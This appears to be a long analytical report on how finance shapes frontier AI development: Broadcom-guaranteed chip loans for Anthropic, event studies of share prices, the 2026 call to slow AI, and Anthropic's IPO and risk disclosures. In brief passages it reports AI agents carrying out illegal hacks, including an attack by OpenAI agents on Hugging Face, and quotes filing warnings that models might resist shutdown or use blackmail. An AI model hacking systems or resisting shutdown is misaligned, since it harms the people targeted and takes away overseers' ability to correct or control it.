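Meta's Hyperion financing has many of the same parts, but Meta itself provides the guarantee. It covers the bondholders' money as well as Blue Owl's investment and a modest profit, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. Blue Owl put in about $3 billion as a shareholder, yet it has protection against loss that Blackstone, a lender in Anthropic's October deal, lacks.

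The Hyperion bonds are rated only one notch below Meta's own, and the investment firm Pimco bought $18 billion of them. Meta chose to pay 6.58 percent, about a percentage point more than on its own bonds, whereas Anthropic probably had no cheaper way to borrow $35 billion in June. The similar interest rates don't mean that lenders had similar doubts about the two projects. Hyperion's lenders were happy to rely on Meta, the tenant, while most of Anthropic's wanted backing from someone else.

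### Whether Anthropic got fewer chips

Lenders charged more, and some refused to lend, but Anthropic kept the chips and Broadcom took on the risk. There is no public sign of a delay. Anthropic said in April that its new TPU capacity would begin to arrive in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Reportedly Lines Up $60B AI Chip Financing As Anthropic Expands Compute*, and the October announcement gave the same year. A delay of several months could still fall within that year.

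The smaller size of the October loan more strongly hints at a constraint. The $63 billion agreed was $37 billion less than the amount discussed in August, and at $42 billion per gigawatt, that difference would have paid for almost another gigawatt. But the August figure of $100 billion was the top of a range in early talks, and other customers might have used some of the chips. Anthropic's stated rent for Broadcom-related equipment was $125.2 billion in its October filing and $161.2 billion in its November prospectus, so unless the two figures cover different leases, the company was not cutting back.

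Anthropic might still have gotten the chips even if the October loan had failed completely. The leases already existed, so Broadcom would have had a strong reason to find another lender or carry more of the cost itself. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, though it had many other bills to pay.

Epoch AI concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The October deal supports that view for Anthropic, which had a supplier willing to guarantee its debts and customers who were buying more every month, but it is weak evidence about a developer that had neither. Both deals succeeded, and borrowers rarely announce the loans they fail to get, so these examples don't show how often lenders refuse. The deals were for chips arriving mainly from mid-2026 onwards, so they explain little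 about models that Anthropic had already trained.

### How many loans Broadcom can guarantee

After the June deal, the rating agency S&P called Broadcom's backstop a "debt-like obligation" that would have a "modestly negative impact" on the company's credit, according to Newsquawk's *Broadcom (AVGO) reportedly backs a USD 35bln AI chip order*. Moody's, another rating agency, described Broadcom as one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that the risk would grow if it did several such deals in a short time to meet frontier developers' needs.

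Broadcom's two guarantees could cost it up to $72 billion, though they are unlikely to peak at the same time. Its business generated about $10.5 billion of cash in the quarter that ended in early May, so that maximum equals almost seven quarters of cash. Broadcom could probably survive that, but the June platform is meant to finance more than 20 gigawatts, which The Information estimated could mean about $700 billion of chip purchases. If Broadcom backed the same share of those purchases as it did in October, its guarantees would total more than $480 billion, or over eleven years of cash at the same rate. It would never owe all of this at once, because rent payments would reduce the older guarantees as new ones began.

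If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would also lose sales just as lenders called on its guarantee, because Anthropic is expected to become its largest chip-design customer in 2027. Semafor compares such guarantors to the bond insurers Ambac and MBIA, which backed more than $1 trillion of debt before the 2008 financial crisis. When rating agencies downgraded the insurers, every bond they had insured lost its high rating too. By November 2026 investors were already paying much more to insure against a Broadcom default, according to Bloomberg.

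Broadcom has a commercial reason to keep taking the risk. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Fortune that Broadcom needs such arrangements to compete with Nvidia, which also supports financing for some large customers. If Broadcom became more cautious, it could lose orders to Nvidia, and Anthropic might then get its guarantee from another chipmaker.

This kind of finance can influence which chips a developer uses and how urgently it needs sales. Broadcom, Google and AMD each tie some of their funding for Anthropic to their own equipment. Anthropic's convertible notes from Broadcom would normally carry 9 percent interest, rising to 13 percent if Anthropic misses agreed revenue conditions. Anthropic says selling shares to the public could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and funding sources.

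## How share prices react to model releases, spending plans and a call to slow down

A loan takes weeks or months to negotiate, but shareholders can respond to news within seconds. Economists measure their response with an event study, which compares a share's return in a short window around the news with the return expected from the rest of the market's movements.

Suppose a chipmaker's shares usually move 1.5 percent when the whole market moves 1 percent. On the day a customer announces a huge order, the market rises 1 percent and the chipmaker rises 4 percent. The market explains 1.5 points of the rise. The other 2.5 points are the abnormal return, which the economist attributes to the order. In general, if the share returns *R* on a day when the market returns *M*, and past prices supply the numbers *a* and *b*,

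abnormal return = *R* − (*a* + *bM*).

Adding up the abnormal returns for each day in the window gives the total reaction.

The method needs many events, each involving news that surprised people on a known date when little else was happening. If a share's abnormal return typically varies by 2 percent a day, chance typically moves the share's five-day abnormal return by about 4.5 percent, which would hide a real effect of 2 percent. Averaging 29 similar events cuts the typical error to about 0.8 percent.

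### When a new model comes out

Shares in companies that benefit when people use more AI have tended to do well when a leading developer releases a model. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) identified these companies in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* using data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 models. They combined weekly growth in text volume, spending and user numbers into one index. They then sorted companies into five groups by an estimate of how closely each company's shares had followed the index over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for movements in the overall market.

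The frontier releases were 29 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Over the five trading days after a release, the most exposed group beat the least exposed by 1.7 percent, compared with 0.34 percent in an average week without a frontier release. Adjusting for characteristics that often affect returns, such as company size and recent share performance, reduced the release effect to 0.9 percent. Chance could produce a gap that large almost one time in ten.

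Share prices responded less to 36 releases by other developers. In a longer window of 16 trading days, starting five days before the release, the gap reached about 3.5 percent for frontier models and about 2 percent for the others. Some of the gain on frontier models came before the release, perhaps because news had leaked. But 65 windows of this length can't fit into roughly 540 days of share data without overlapping, so some price movements count towards more than one release.

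A company can count as "exposed" without being an AI company. Among large American companies, the advertising software firm AppLovin had the highest exposure, while the chipmaker AMD had one of the most negative. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares at the time, so the result provides little evidence about whether a developer's own shareholders gain from a release. It is also a comparison between winners and losers, so a pension fund that owned both might have gained nothing.

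New models could also affect developers' borrowing costs. In theory, people who expect either enormous wealth or human extinction have less reason to save, so long-term interest rates should rise as either becomes more likely. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) looked for changes in rates around 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025. Yields on long-dated US government bonds fell by about 10 basis points around the typical release of a closed model, which the developer keeps on its own servers. They rose by about the same amount around the typical release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The net change across all the releases was roughly zero.

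An earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi covered mostly closed models. Its estimates implied that releases in 2023 and 2024 had together lowered long-term government yields by a surprisingly large 1.5 percentage points. Adding the open models removes most of that effect. Björkegren also considers explanations unrelated to beliefs about AI, including that open and closed models happened to be released at different moments in the bond market. The results for share prices were too noisy to support firm conclusions.

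Even if releases caused these movements, 10 basis points on a $10 billion loan is only $10 million a year in interest. Spreads for data-centre borrowers widened by more than ten times as much in the autumn of 2026.

### A safety risk that the data could not test

If investors dislike a risk and can't avoid it by diversifying, they should pay less for the shares most exposed to it, and those shares should earn more on average. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) looked for this pattern using 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risks published between 2016 and 2025.

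Shen used software to sort the articles' vocabulary into topics, then matched the topics to seven categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of possible harms. Shen built a daily news index for each category that matched and estimated how every company's shares responded to unexpected changes in the index.

Shen could not test how share prices respond to news about AI safety and failures. None of the topics matched that category's definition closely enough to give it any weight, so there was no index to compare with share prices. The study therefore doesn't show whether investors care about AI safety. The newspaper did cover the subject, and one of Shen's examples of an AI-risk article is about a prominent researcher's fear of human extinction. Such articles probably ended up in broader topics.

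Of the four categories that Shen could test, only misinformation was reliably linked to returns. Shares that responded most positively to the misinformation index later outperformed those that responded most negatively by 0.49 to 0.57 percent a month, after adjusting for standard influences on returns. Without that adjustment, the gap was 0.43 percent a month, which could easily be due to chance.

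Even this result may have little to do with false information. The index came from a single topic about elections, politics and AI regulation, and it peaked around events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act. Shen interprets it as a measure of how clear AI policy is. If so, shareholders want a higher return for owning companies that do badly when AI policy is unclear.

### When companies spend more

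Companies usually announce their spending plans and profits together, so it can be hard to tell which moved the share price. Their decisions sometimes give a better idea of what they expect shareholders to dislike. For example, Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta chose its expensive financing for Hyperion largely to protect its share price.

By the autumn of 2026, many shareholders were worried about spending. On 15 October, CoreWeave's shares and bonds fell sharply in a sell-off that also hurt chipmakers and other neoclouds, according to CNA's *Exclusive-Investors temper Anthropic IPO valuation expectations over revenue growth slowdown, sources say*. Gavin Ezekowitz, an investment manager quoted in Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026), thought the market might be moving away from paying for compute "at any cost".

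Anthropic found plenty of buyers for its shares a month later, despite an enormous compute bill. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases. The company owed $70.7 billion of this in the year to September 2027, slightly more than it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. CoreWeave and Anthropic differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that shareholders feared spending that relied on debt more than spending in general.

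### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling on the whole industry to slow the improvement of AI models. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to make them safer.

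Amodei gave two reasons for acting then, according to Hindustan Times. The first was that AI capabilities were growing faster than anyone's understanding of how to control them, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was that AI agents had carried out several illegal hacks, including an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. The week before, Anthropic researchers had said publicly that some people at the company seriously feared AI could wipe out humanity within years.

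He promised to give outside evaluators the same access to Anthropic's models as its employees have. He also wanted US regulation of frontier models, an international regime that included China, and voluntary cooperation between developers in the meantime. He asked the US government for a legal waiver so that developers could discuss slowing down without breaking competition law.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX supported the call to slow down. Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI no longer planned to list in 2026 and that, given everything happening with safety, it was an "ill-advised moment to go public". His remark is weak evidence that the alarm had closed the stock market to AI developers, because OpenAI had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready before 2027, and Hindustan Times took the remark as a dig at Anthropic. OpenAI was also in talks to raise money privately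 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to New York Times reporters Hirsch, Muppidi and colleagues.

Some critics thought the call would expose Anthropic to huge costs, and others thought it was unnecessary. David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's chief AI adviser, had warned that a catastrophe could bring the "mother of all product-liability lawsuits". He also said that if Anthropic and OpenAI believed in slowing down, they should do it themselves. Trump dismissed the concerns and said beating China mattered most.

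Investors were calmer. Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital had helped lead Anthropic's latest funding round, wrote that the listing would go ahead and that "the market knows how to price risk". His stake gave him an interest in saying so. Several investors told Hirsch and colleagues that Anthropic could keep growing even if it slowed some development, because most of its revenue came from businesses that had only begun to use AI. Craig Coben, a former head of share sales at Bank of America, compared the danger to political risk, which investors eventually "just deal with".

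Hindustan Times argued that a pause might help Anthropic. It said Anthropic's models were already more capable than most business customers needed, and that a pause that also applied to makers of cheap open-weight models would slow some of the rivals taking Anthropic's customers. The main risk it described for investors was that the alarm might add to public anger about jobs and electricity prices, which could lead politicians to halt AI development or freeze data-centre construction.

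Share prices don't clearly show how investors responded, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares and 12 September was a Saturday, so nobody could trade on American exchanges until Monday. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia, expected Anthropic to watch listed AI companies over the following days. He thought a fall across the whole sector might make Anthropic reconsider its listing, but a modest fall would not delay the listing for long.

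An event study of that Monday would have to use companies such as Nvidia, Broadcom and Alphabet, and it's not obvious which way each share price should have moved. Slower development could mean fewer chip sales for Nvidia. Alphabet might earn less from its stake in Anthropic and from renting compute to it, but gain if Google caught up in the meantime. Altman's announcement, the researchers' warnings and Trump's response also came within about a week of the essay, so prices would reflect them too.

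AI and chip shares fell in the weeks before Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* described Anthropic's confidential prospectus, but investors had many other reasons to sell. The article also noted that the company launched a new model, Opus 5.5, soon after calling for a slowdown.

### Why the valuation fell

Later in September, after the call to slow down, investors were still citing Anthropic's growth to justify the hoped-for $2 trillion valuation, according to Hirsch and colleagues. They reported that the company's annualised revenue was on course to pass $100 billion by the end of the year.

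In mid-October some investors began to discuss $1.5 trillion instead. Anthropic had just announced at an investor day that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45 percent from the second quarter, when revenue had more than doubled. People familiar with the discussions told CNA that the slowdown in growth disappointed some investors, who were also worried about the rising cost of financing AI.

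The growth figure itself may have caused only a small part of the 25 percent fall from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Prediction markets marked Anthropic down by about 4 percent on the news, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Thezvi thinks traders already knew that Anthropic had had a difficult quarter. Users disliked several of its new models, and OpenAI's Astra had impressed people. The wider sell-off probably explains much of the rest, since at the worst point of the sell-off some on Wall Street suggested a valuation as low as $1.1 trillion, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*.

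Some later reports made the fall look larger than it was because they counted shares differently. At $78 a share, the top of the price range Anthropic set on 10 November, the company was worth about $1.02 trillion, counting the shares that would exist after the sale. A fully diluted valuation also counts shares that employees and noteholders may receive later. Closing-day figures in The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) imply about 18 billion shares on that basis, or about $1.4 trillion at $78 a share.

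| Date | Price per share | Approximate fully diluted valuation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November, bottom of the range | $70 | $1.26 trillion |
| 10 November, top of the range | $78 | $1.40 trillion |
| 18 November, final price | $83 | $1.49 trillion |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $2.01 trillion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.75 trillion |

### The share sale

Orders for shares in Anthropic's initial public offering reached about twice the number available by the end of the first day of investor meetings, and six times by the end of the third, people familiar with the sale told Reuters (Vinn, Wang and Hu, *Exclusive-Investors flock to Anthropic IPO but question durability of AI lead*). SpaceX, which listed in June, took two days to reach twice as many orders as shares. Investors often ask for more shares than they want when they expect to receive only a fraction, so the ratio overstates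 real demand.

Many details of the business were still unclear to buyers. One investor said the company had not fully answered some questions, and at one group meeting the banks' representatives mostly read from prepared remarks. Banks expected revenue of $270 billion to $280 billion in 2028, while one investor who decided not to buy expected about 30 percent less.

Anthropic set the final price of its IPO at $83 a share on 18 November, above the top of its range, and increased the number of shares. Its amended filing of 10 November had offered 825 million shares at up to $78, for a maximum of $64.4 billion. *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) quotes a company statement that gives the final number as 980 million, which raised $81.3 billion at $83 each. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) can't confirm that total because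 it dates from 26 October, before the company had set a price.

About $2 billion of that went to Anthropic's co-founders, who sold some of their own shares, and the company received the other $79.4 billion before fees. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bringing the total to the widely reported $107.3 billion, of which about $105.4 billion was new money for Anthropic. The banks that arranged the sale could also buy up to 147 million more shares, which would add up to $12.2 billion.

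The private buyers supply Anthropic with chips or compute, so about a quarter of its new money was the kind of circular financing that Barr described.

On 19 November, Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which was 17 percent above the sale price. The Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, fell just over 2 percent that day, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). Anthropic beat the index by about 19 percentage points.

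That isn't an abnormal return in the event-study sense, because the shares had no trading history from which to estimate a normal return. Anthropic and its banks had also chosen the price from which it was measured. About half the institutions that ordered shares received none, so many of them still wanted to buy when trading began. Anyone who bought at the opening price had lost about 13 percent by the close.

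The same day, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required. He added that it would not bend to business or political pressure, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Buyers of the shares had already heard much the same from him in September.

Many other things were affecting share prices that autumn. The Nasdaq 100 had fallen 4.4 percent in the week before the listing, and Jensen Huang had just left as chief executive of Nvidia. WPXI's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* also mentions higher borrowing costs, fear of an AI bubble, growing public hostility to AI and the prospect of stricter regulation under a Democratic-led Congress.

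### Whether shareholders penalised the promise

The promise did not prevent a record share sale, and reporters mostly attribute the fall in valuation to slower growth and the wider sell-off. Vinn and colleagues report that during the sale, investors mainly wanted to know whether Anthropic could stay ahead as Google caught up, and whether Claude could succeed beyond coding.

Investors may still have penalized Anthropic by an amount too small to detect. If investors discount future profits at 10 percent a year, delaying all of Anthropic's profits by six months would reduce their value by about 5 percent. On a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that is about $70 billion, which would be easy to miss when estimates of the company's worth had ranged from $1.1 trillion to $2 trillion within a few months.

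Investors could have paid so much because they thought the promise was empty. Anthropic had released two major models since the September call, the second, Claude Fable 5.2, the day before it began meeting investors. Investors could also have paid that much while believing Amodei was sincere. After reading the prospectus closely, thezvi concluded that Anthropic would give evaluators their access whatever its rivals did, but would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too. Its business plan depended on using AI to speed up its own research, and it expected to lose to competitors otherwise.

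The most likely explanation for the calm response is that investors thought Anthropic was unlikely to slow down alone, which would risk losing the lead they were asking about. If every frontier developer slowed at once, Anthropic could keep that lead and continue selling to businesses that had barely started using its models. The strong demand for shares therefore doesn't show how investors would treat a developer that held back a model while its rivals went ahead.

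The third quarter gives a rough idea of what such a developer might face. Anthropic fell behind OpenAI for a few months, its growth slowed, and some investors began discussing a valuation $500 billion lower. The market-wide sell-off makes it impossible to tell how much of this came from falling behind. Still, shareholders who reacted to a single quarter of 45 percent growth would probably lose patience if a long safety delay sent customers to a competitor.

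A lower share price would have only modestly affected Anthropic's compute in the near term. If investors had paid 5 percent less per share in November, the company would have raised about $4 billion less in the public sale, or roughly three weeks of the compute payments due over the following year. It could have made up the difference by selling slightly more shares.

Shareholders may now have even less influence over Anthropic's funding. The listing left the company with about $230 billion in cash, according to The Irish Times, and it has indicated it probably won't sell more shares for the foreseeable future. If investors sold their shares over a delayed model, Anthropic would still have that cash, though a long fall in the share price might make lenders more cautious.

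Such a fall could easily be unrelated to safety. The National reports that the research firm PitchBook expects 2027 to be the weakest year in its forecast for the shares, as early investors and employees become free to sell in stages.

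## What investors asked developers to say, and what they said

Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, some investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to sound more cheerful about AI. Such a change might help a company build faster, because an executive's public warnings may persuade politicians to regulate developers or residents to oppose a data centre.

### What investors complained about

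The best-known complaint appears in *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* by Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati (2026), a profile published by The Information in August, which reports that some major money managers wished Amodei would "stop scaring everyone" about the danger AI poses to humanity. The quotation comes from one unnamed fund manager who had met with Anthropic. The profile doesn't say that the manager told Amodei this or asked anyone at the company to change anything. Later coverage, such as HK01's *屢發AI末世論 Anthropic上市前夕 傳要CEO轉口風免嚇壞市場*, repeats the quotation without adding a source.

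The profile also reports that, at a meeting with investors and advisers earlier in the year, one director suggested a "charm offensive" like those Microsoft and Facebook had run in their boom years, emphasizing benefits such as drug discovery. Amodei refused. "The stakes here are more existential," he said, according to one person present. During the World Cup, Anthropic instead ran a television advertisement that opened with dark images, including a row of tombstones.

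Several existing investors told Weinberg and colleagues that people in their private chats complained about Amodei's support for regulation, which they thought was hurting Anthropic and the rest of the industry. The investors also said they had little influence on him. Before investing, one wrote in his notes that he didn't think Amodei cared about making money. He considered this an unusual risk but invested anyway.

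In August, Gavin Baker, another technology investor, argued on a podcast and on X that Amodei's warnings had helped fuel a backlash against data centres, and asked him to be "a more positive advocate for his own industry", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings*. Amodei replied that he had talked about risks and benefits about equally. He blamed the backlash on a wider distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry. He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they hadn't yet delivered the benefits they had promised.

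Some people on the investors' side wanted to hear more about the dangers. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst advised investors to check the prospectus for serious safety incidents and for any sign that stronger safeguards might slow product releases. Prospective buyers need this information to decide what to pay for the shares, though existing shareholders may prefer less talk of it.

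There is decent evidence that investors complained, almost all of it from anonymous sources, but these accounts contain no evidence that Amodei gave in.

### Why a prospectus lists so many dangers

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the registration document for a share sale, to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). From then on, its lawyers had to describe the company's risks in writing.

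SEC rules require a company to disclose its material risks, those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy or sell. American law also lets people who buy newly issued shares sue if the offering document left out something important. They can claim up to the difference between what they paid and what the shares are worth when they sue.

Suppose a company sells 980 million shares at $83, as Anthropic later did, and fails to mention a danger that has a 1 percent chance of halving the share price. If the price halved, buyers could claim up to about $41 billion, so the omission has an expected cost of up to about $400 million. Disclosing the danger takes one paragraph, which is unlikely to deter buyers because they expect a prospectus to contain dozens like it. Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales at the University of Florida, said in CBS News'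 *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

This makes a long list a poor guide to what executives fear. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites cybersecurity studies that found companies' warnings were associated with later breaches. That link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to include such warnings regardless of their exposure.

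### How Anthropic described the danger

Reporters counted the pages on risk in Anthropic's September draft, in the S-1 it published on 26 October, and in SpaceX's prospectus.

| Document | Pages on risk | Total pages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | About 80 | 261 | 31 percent |
| Anthropic's public S-1 | 93 | 335 | 28 percent |
| SpaceX's prospectus | About 38 | 277 | 14 percent |

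The draft and SpaceX figures come from Wang and Soni (2026), *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, which counted only the main body of each document. The public S-1 figures come from an Associated Press article on Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, which may have counted differently. A difference in counting could easily explain the small drop in Anthropic's share. The gap with SpaceX is too large for that, but the page counts also include ordinary risks such as losing key staff.

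In the public S-1, Anthropic discussed concerns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. It warned that models might "resist shutdown" or resort to blackmail. Reporters had quoted much the same language from the September draft, so if anyone asked Anthropic to remove it in October, they failed, though an earlier draft might have been blunter.

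Anthropic told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals without similar constraints, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. It also said that staying at the frontier inherently involves a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models, Wang and Soni report. More than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so a shareholder could reasonably conclude that a long pause would be expensive.

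Anthropic listed as a risk that its public positions on safety and regulation could lead to investigations, selective enforcement of rules, lost government contracts and unfavourable visa decisions, according to a Politico report summarised in Newsbeast's Greek news article *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, thinks Anthropic played down the danger "quite a lot". He found only brief mentions of existential risk, all in the passive voice, and thought the company treated controlling its models as a fairly ordinary problem. In his reading, it wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business, and it understated how much it would give up for safety.

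Others found the warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing unusual. Wang and Soni wrote that few companies, if any, had told investors their technology could cause human extinction. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* called the filing one of the wildest of the decade and quoted Anthropic's statement that its approach differs from "that of a typical company". David Hsu, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, told CBS News that this was "not an ordinary technology risk".

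These readers were comparing the S-1 with different things. It is alarming compared with SpaceX's prospectus, but mild compared with what Anthropic's own researchers had been saying. According to The State of AI, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10 percent and that the company did "not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence. In the S-1, Anthropic attributed the warning about humanity's survival to researchers and policymakers, even though it employs some of those researchers.

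Mowshowitz is probably right that the document's language is softer than what many people at Anthropic believe. But a cautious lawyer would have softened it even without pressure from investors, because the company's officers and directors sign it, banks put their names on it, and anyone who later sues Anthropic over an accident can quote it in court.

### Which harms reach company filings

Other companies' filings show what securities law usually gets companies to disclose. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents since 2016 in which AI caused harm, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies involved in at least one of them. They had language models sort the incidents and the companies' risk warnings into the same 24 types of harm, then checked samples by hand. For each incident, they looked at whether the company had warned about that type of harm beforehand and whether it did so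 in its next regular filing.

The researchers could make both comparisons for 1,901 incidents. In half of them, the company never disclosed the type of harm. Companies disclosed it for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 percent of what the researchers call social system harms, such as disinformation and damage to the news media.

Two incidents at Alphabet in November 2024 illustrate the gap. Its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet had already warned investors about. Changes to its search engine also cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet hadn't warned investors about that type of risk, and it didn't add a warning afterwards.

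Companies might disclose more system failures because they write more about them. To test this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. In the shuffled data, companies had warned in advance about 54 percent of system failures and 29 percent of social system harms, on average. The real figures were 62 percent and 1 percent, so chance can't explain why companies almost never warned about social system harms.

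A likelier reason is that a faulty product can lose a company money through lost customers or lawsuits, whereas damage to a country's press rarely gives any one person grounds to sue. This fits the theory that financiers care about harm to outsiders only when someone makes the company pay for it. But Allmendinger and colleagues couldn't observe what the harms cost companies, so some companies may have failed to disclose harms that did hurt them financially.

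Disclosure has improved, with the share of incidents whose type the company never disclosed falling from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. These figures make disclosure look better than it was, because even a vague warning about the right type of harm counts. Only about 1 percent of incidents led a company to add details of the incident to its warning. The study covers only companies that file with the SEC, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both private.

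By this standard, Anthropic's mention of extinction is unusual, since nobody would be left to sue. An investor choosing between two assets may not need the warning either. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and its bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Anthropic may have included the warning because lesser catastrophes could still ruin shareholders, because leaving it out would have looked absurd after what its staff had said that month, or because it wanted people to read it.

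### Cures, before and after the share sale

Amodei had long talked about AI's benefits as well as its dangers. In October 2024 he published an essay arguing that AI could cure depression and lift billions of people out of poverty. Quartz's *AI can alleviate poverty and cure depression* noted that Anthropic was reportedly trying to raise billions of dollars at the time.

In August 2026 he called the claim that AI will cure cancer "more a cliché than it is inspiring" and said most people thought it was deceptive. He made a similar claim to investors in a 42-minute video for the share sale, released on 10 November, saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", according to Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*.

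Kalinic's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'* quotes Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of the drug company Vertex, who called such timelines "complete BS". The AI critic Gary Marcus said the video's promises would have made Elizabeth Holmes blush, referring to the founder who went to prison for defrauding investors in her blood-testing company.

Amodei hadn't changed his forecast, although the contrast looks like a change of message for investors. In August he had also written on X that curing most human disease would be possible in about five to ten years, according to CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease*. He objected to the slogan because people didn't believe it.

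Cures weren't prominent in every investor meeting, either. At early meetings in August, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, focused on the Claude models, the company's coding assistant and sales to businesses, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Holds Early Investor Meetings Ahead Of Potential IPO* (2026). The short account doesn't mention medicine.

Anthropic also had reasons unrelated to shareholders for pursuing biology. It had built a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area for physical experiments. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* (2026), one person familiar with the work told Reuters that Anthropic wanted to tackle neglected diseases before its staff and the public stopped believing that AI was worth the jobs, and possibly the lives, that people might lose because of it.

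Amodei kept talking about danger while he was selling shares. In the video, he said society would trust the company that "gets the risks right". Three days later, at an event for investors, he told JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, "We're very paranoid" about safety. He presented this as good business because it had steered Anthropic towards corporate customers, according to Gomez in *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture*. He also said that Anthropic tended to "under promise and over deliver", which was hard to reconcile with the video.

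At the same event, Amodei admitted that the company faced "enormous uncertainty". The investor Bill Ackman, who attended, said Amodei had impressed him, according to e15's *Šéf AI giganta přiznal obrovskou nejistotu. Investoři mu přesto chtějí svěřit biliony*.

On 19 November, after the share sale, Amodei warned of misuse, economic disruption and loss of control, and said "the most difficult safety work lies ahead of us". He also discussed medicine, but more cautiously, saying that AI "could" compress a century of progress into a decade and that clinical trials would still take time, according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*. The promises of cures were boldest while Anthropic was raising money, which is some evidence that he adjusted his emphasis for investors, though it rests on a handful of speeches.

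### The remark that OpenAI took back

OpenAI made a much clearer retreat in November 2025. Its finance chief suggested that the US government should "backstop" the company's infrastructure loans, but later retracted the suggestion, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic Chief Dario Amodei warns of AI bubble*. With such a guarantee, lenders could charge OpenAI little more interest than they charge the government.

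A White House adviser responded by rejecting "AI bailouts". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said the company didn't want government guarantees for data centres, and that "if we get it wrong, that's on us", according to Semafor's *AI stocks fall on valuation concerns* (2025).

AI shares were already falling that week, so executives had reason to worry about how investors would take the remark, but the objection on record came from the White House. Lenders would have welcomed the guarantee because taxpayers would have absorbed their losses. The episode shows how quickly a developer can disown a statement that causes trouble, but Amodei kept warning about extinction even after those warnings had caused trouble for years.

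### Pressure, marketing or belief

If investors were softening Amodei's message, he should have sounded gentler when he needed their money than when he didn't. His enthusiasm about cures and the muted language that Mowshowitz noticed fit this. The tombstones, the rejected charm offensive and the essay calling for a slowdown, which he published two months before the listing, count against it. He warned about danger no less than before, so at most investors seem to have got him to talk more about medicine.

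Critics have suggested the warnings are a sales technique. In June, days after OpenAI and Anthropic announced their confidential filings, Marcus said their talk of a possible slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing" meant to calm public anger about AI. David Sacks has accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would sideline its competitors. Both accusations appear in The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*.

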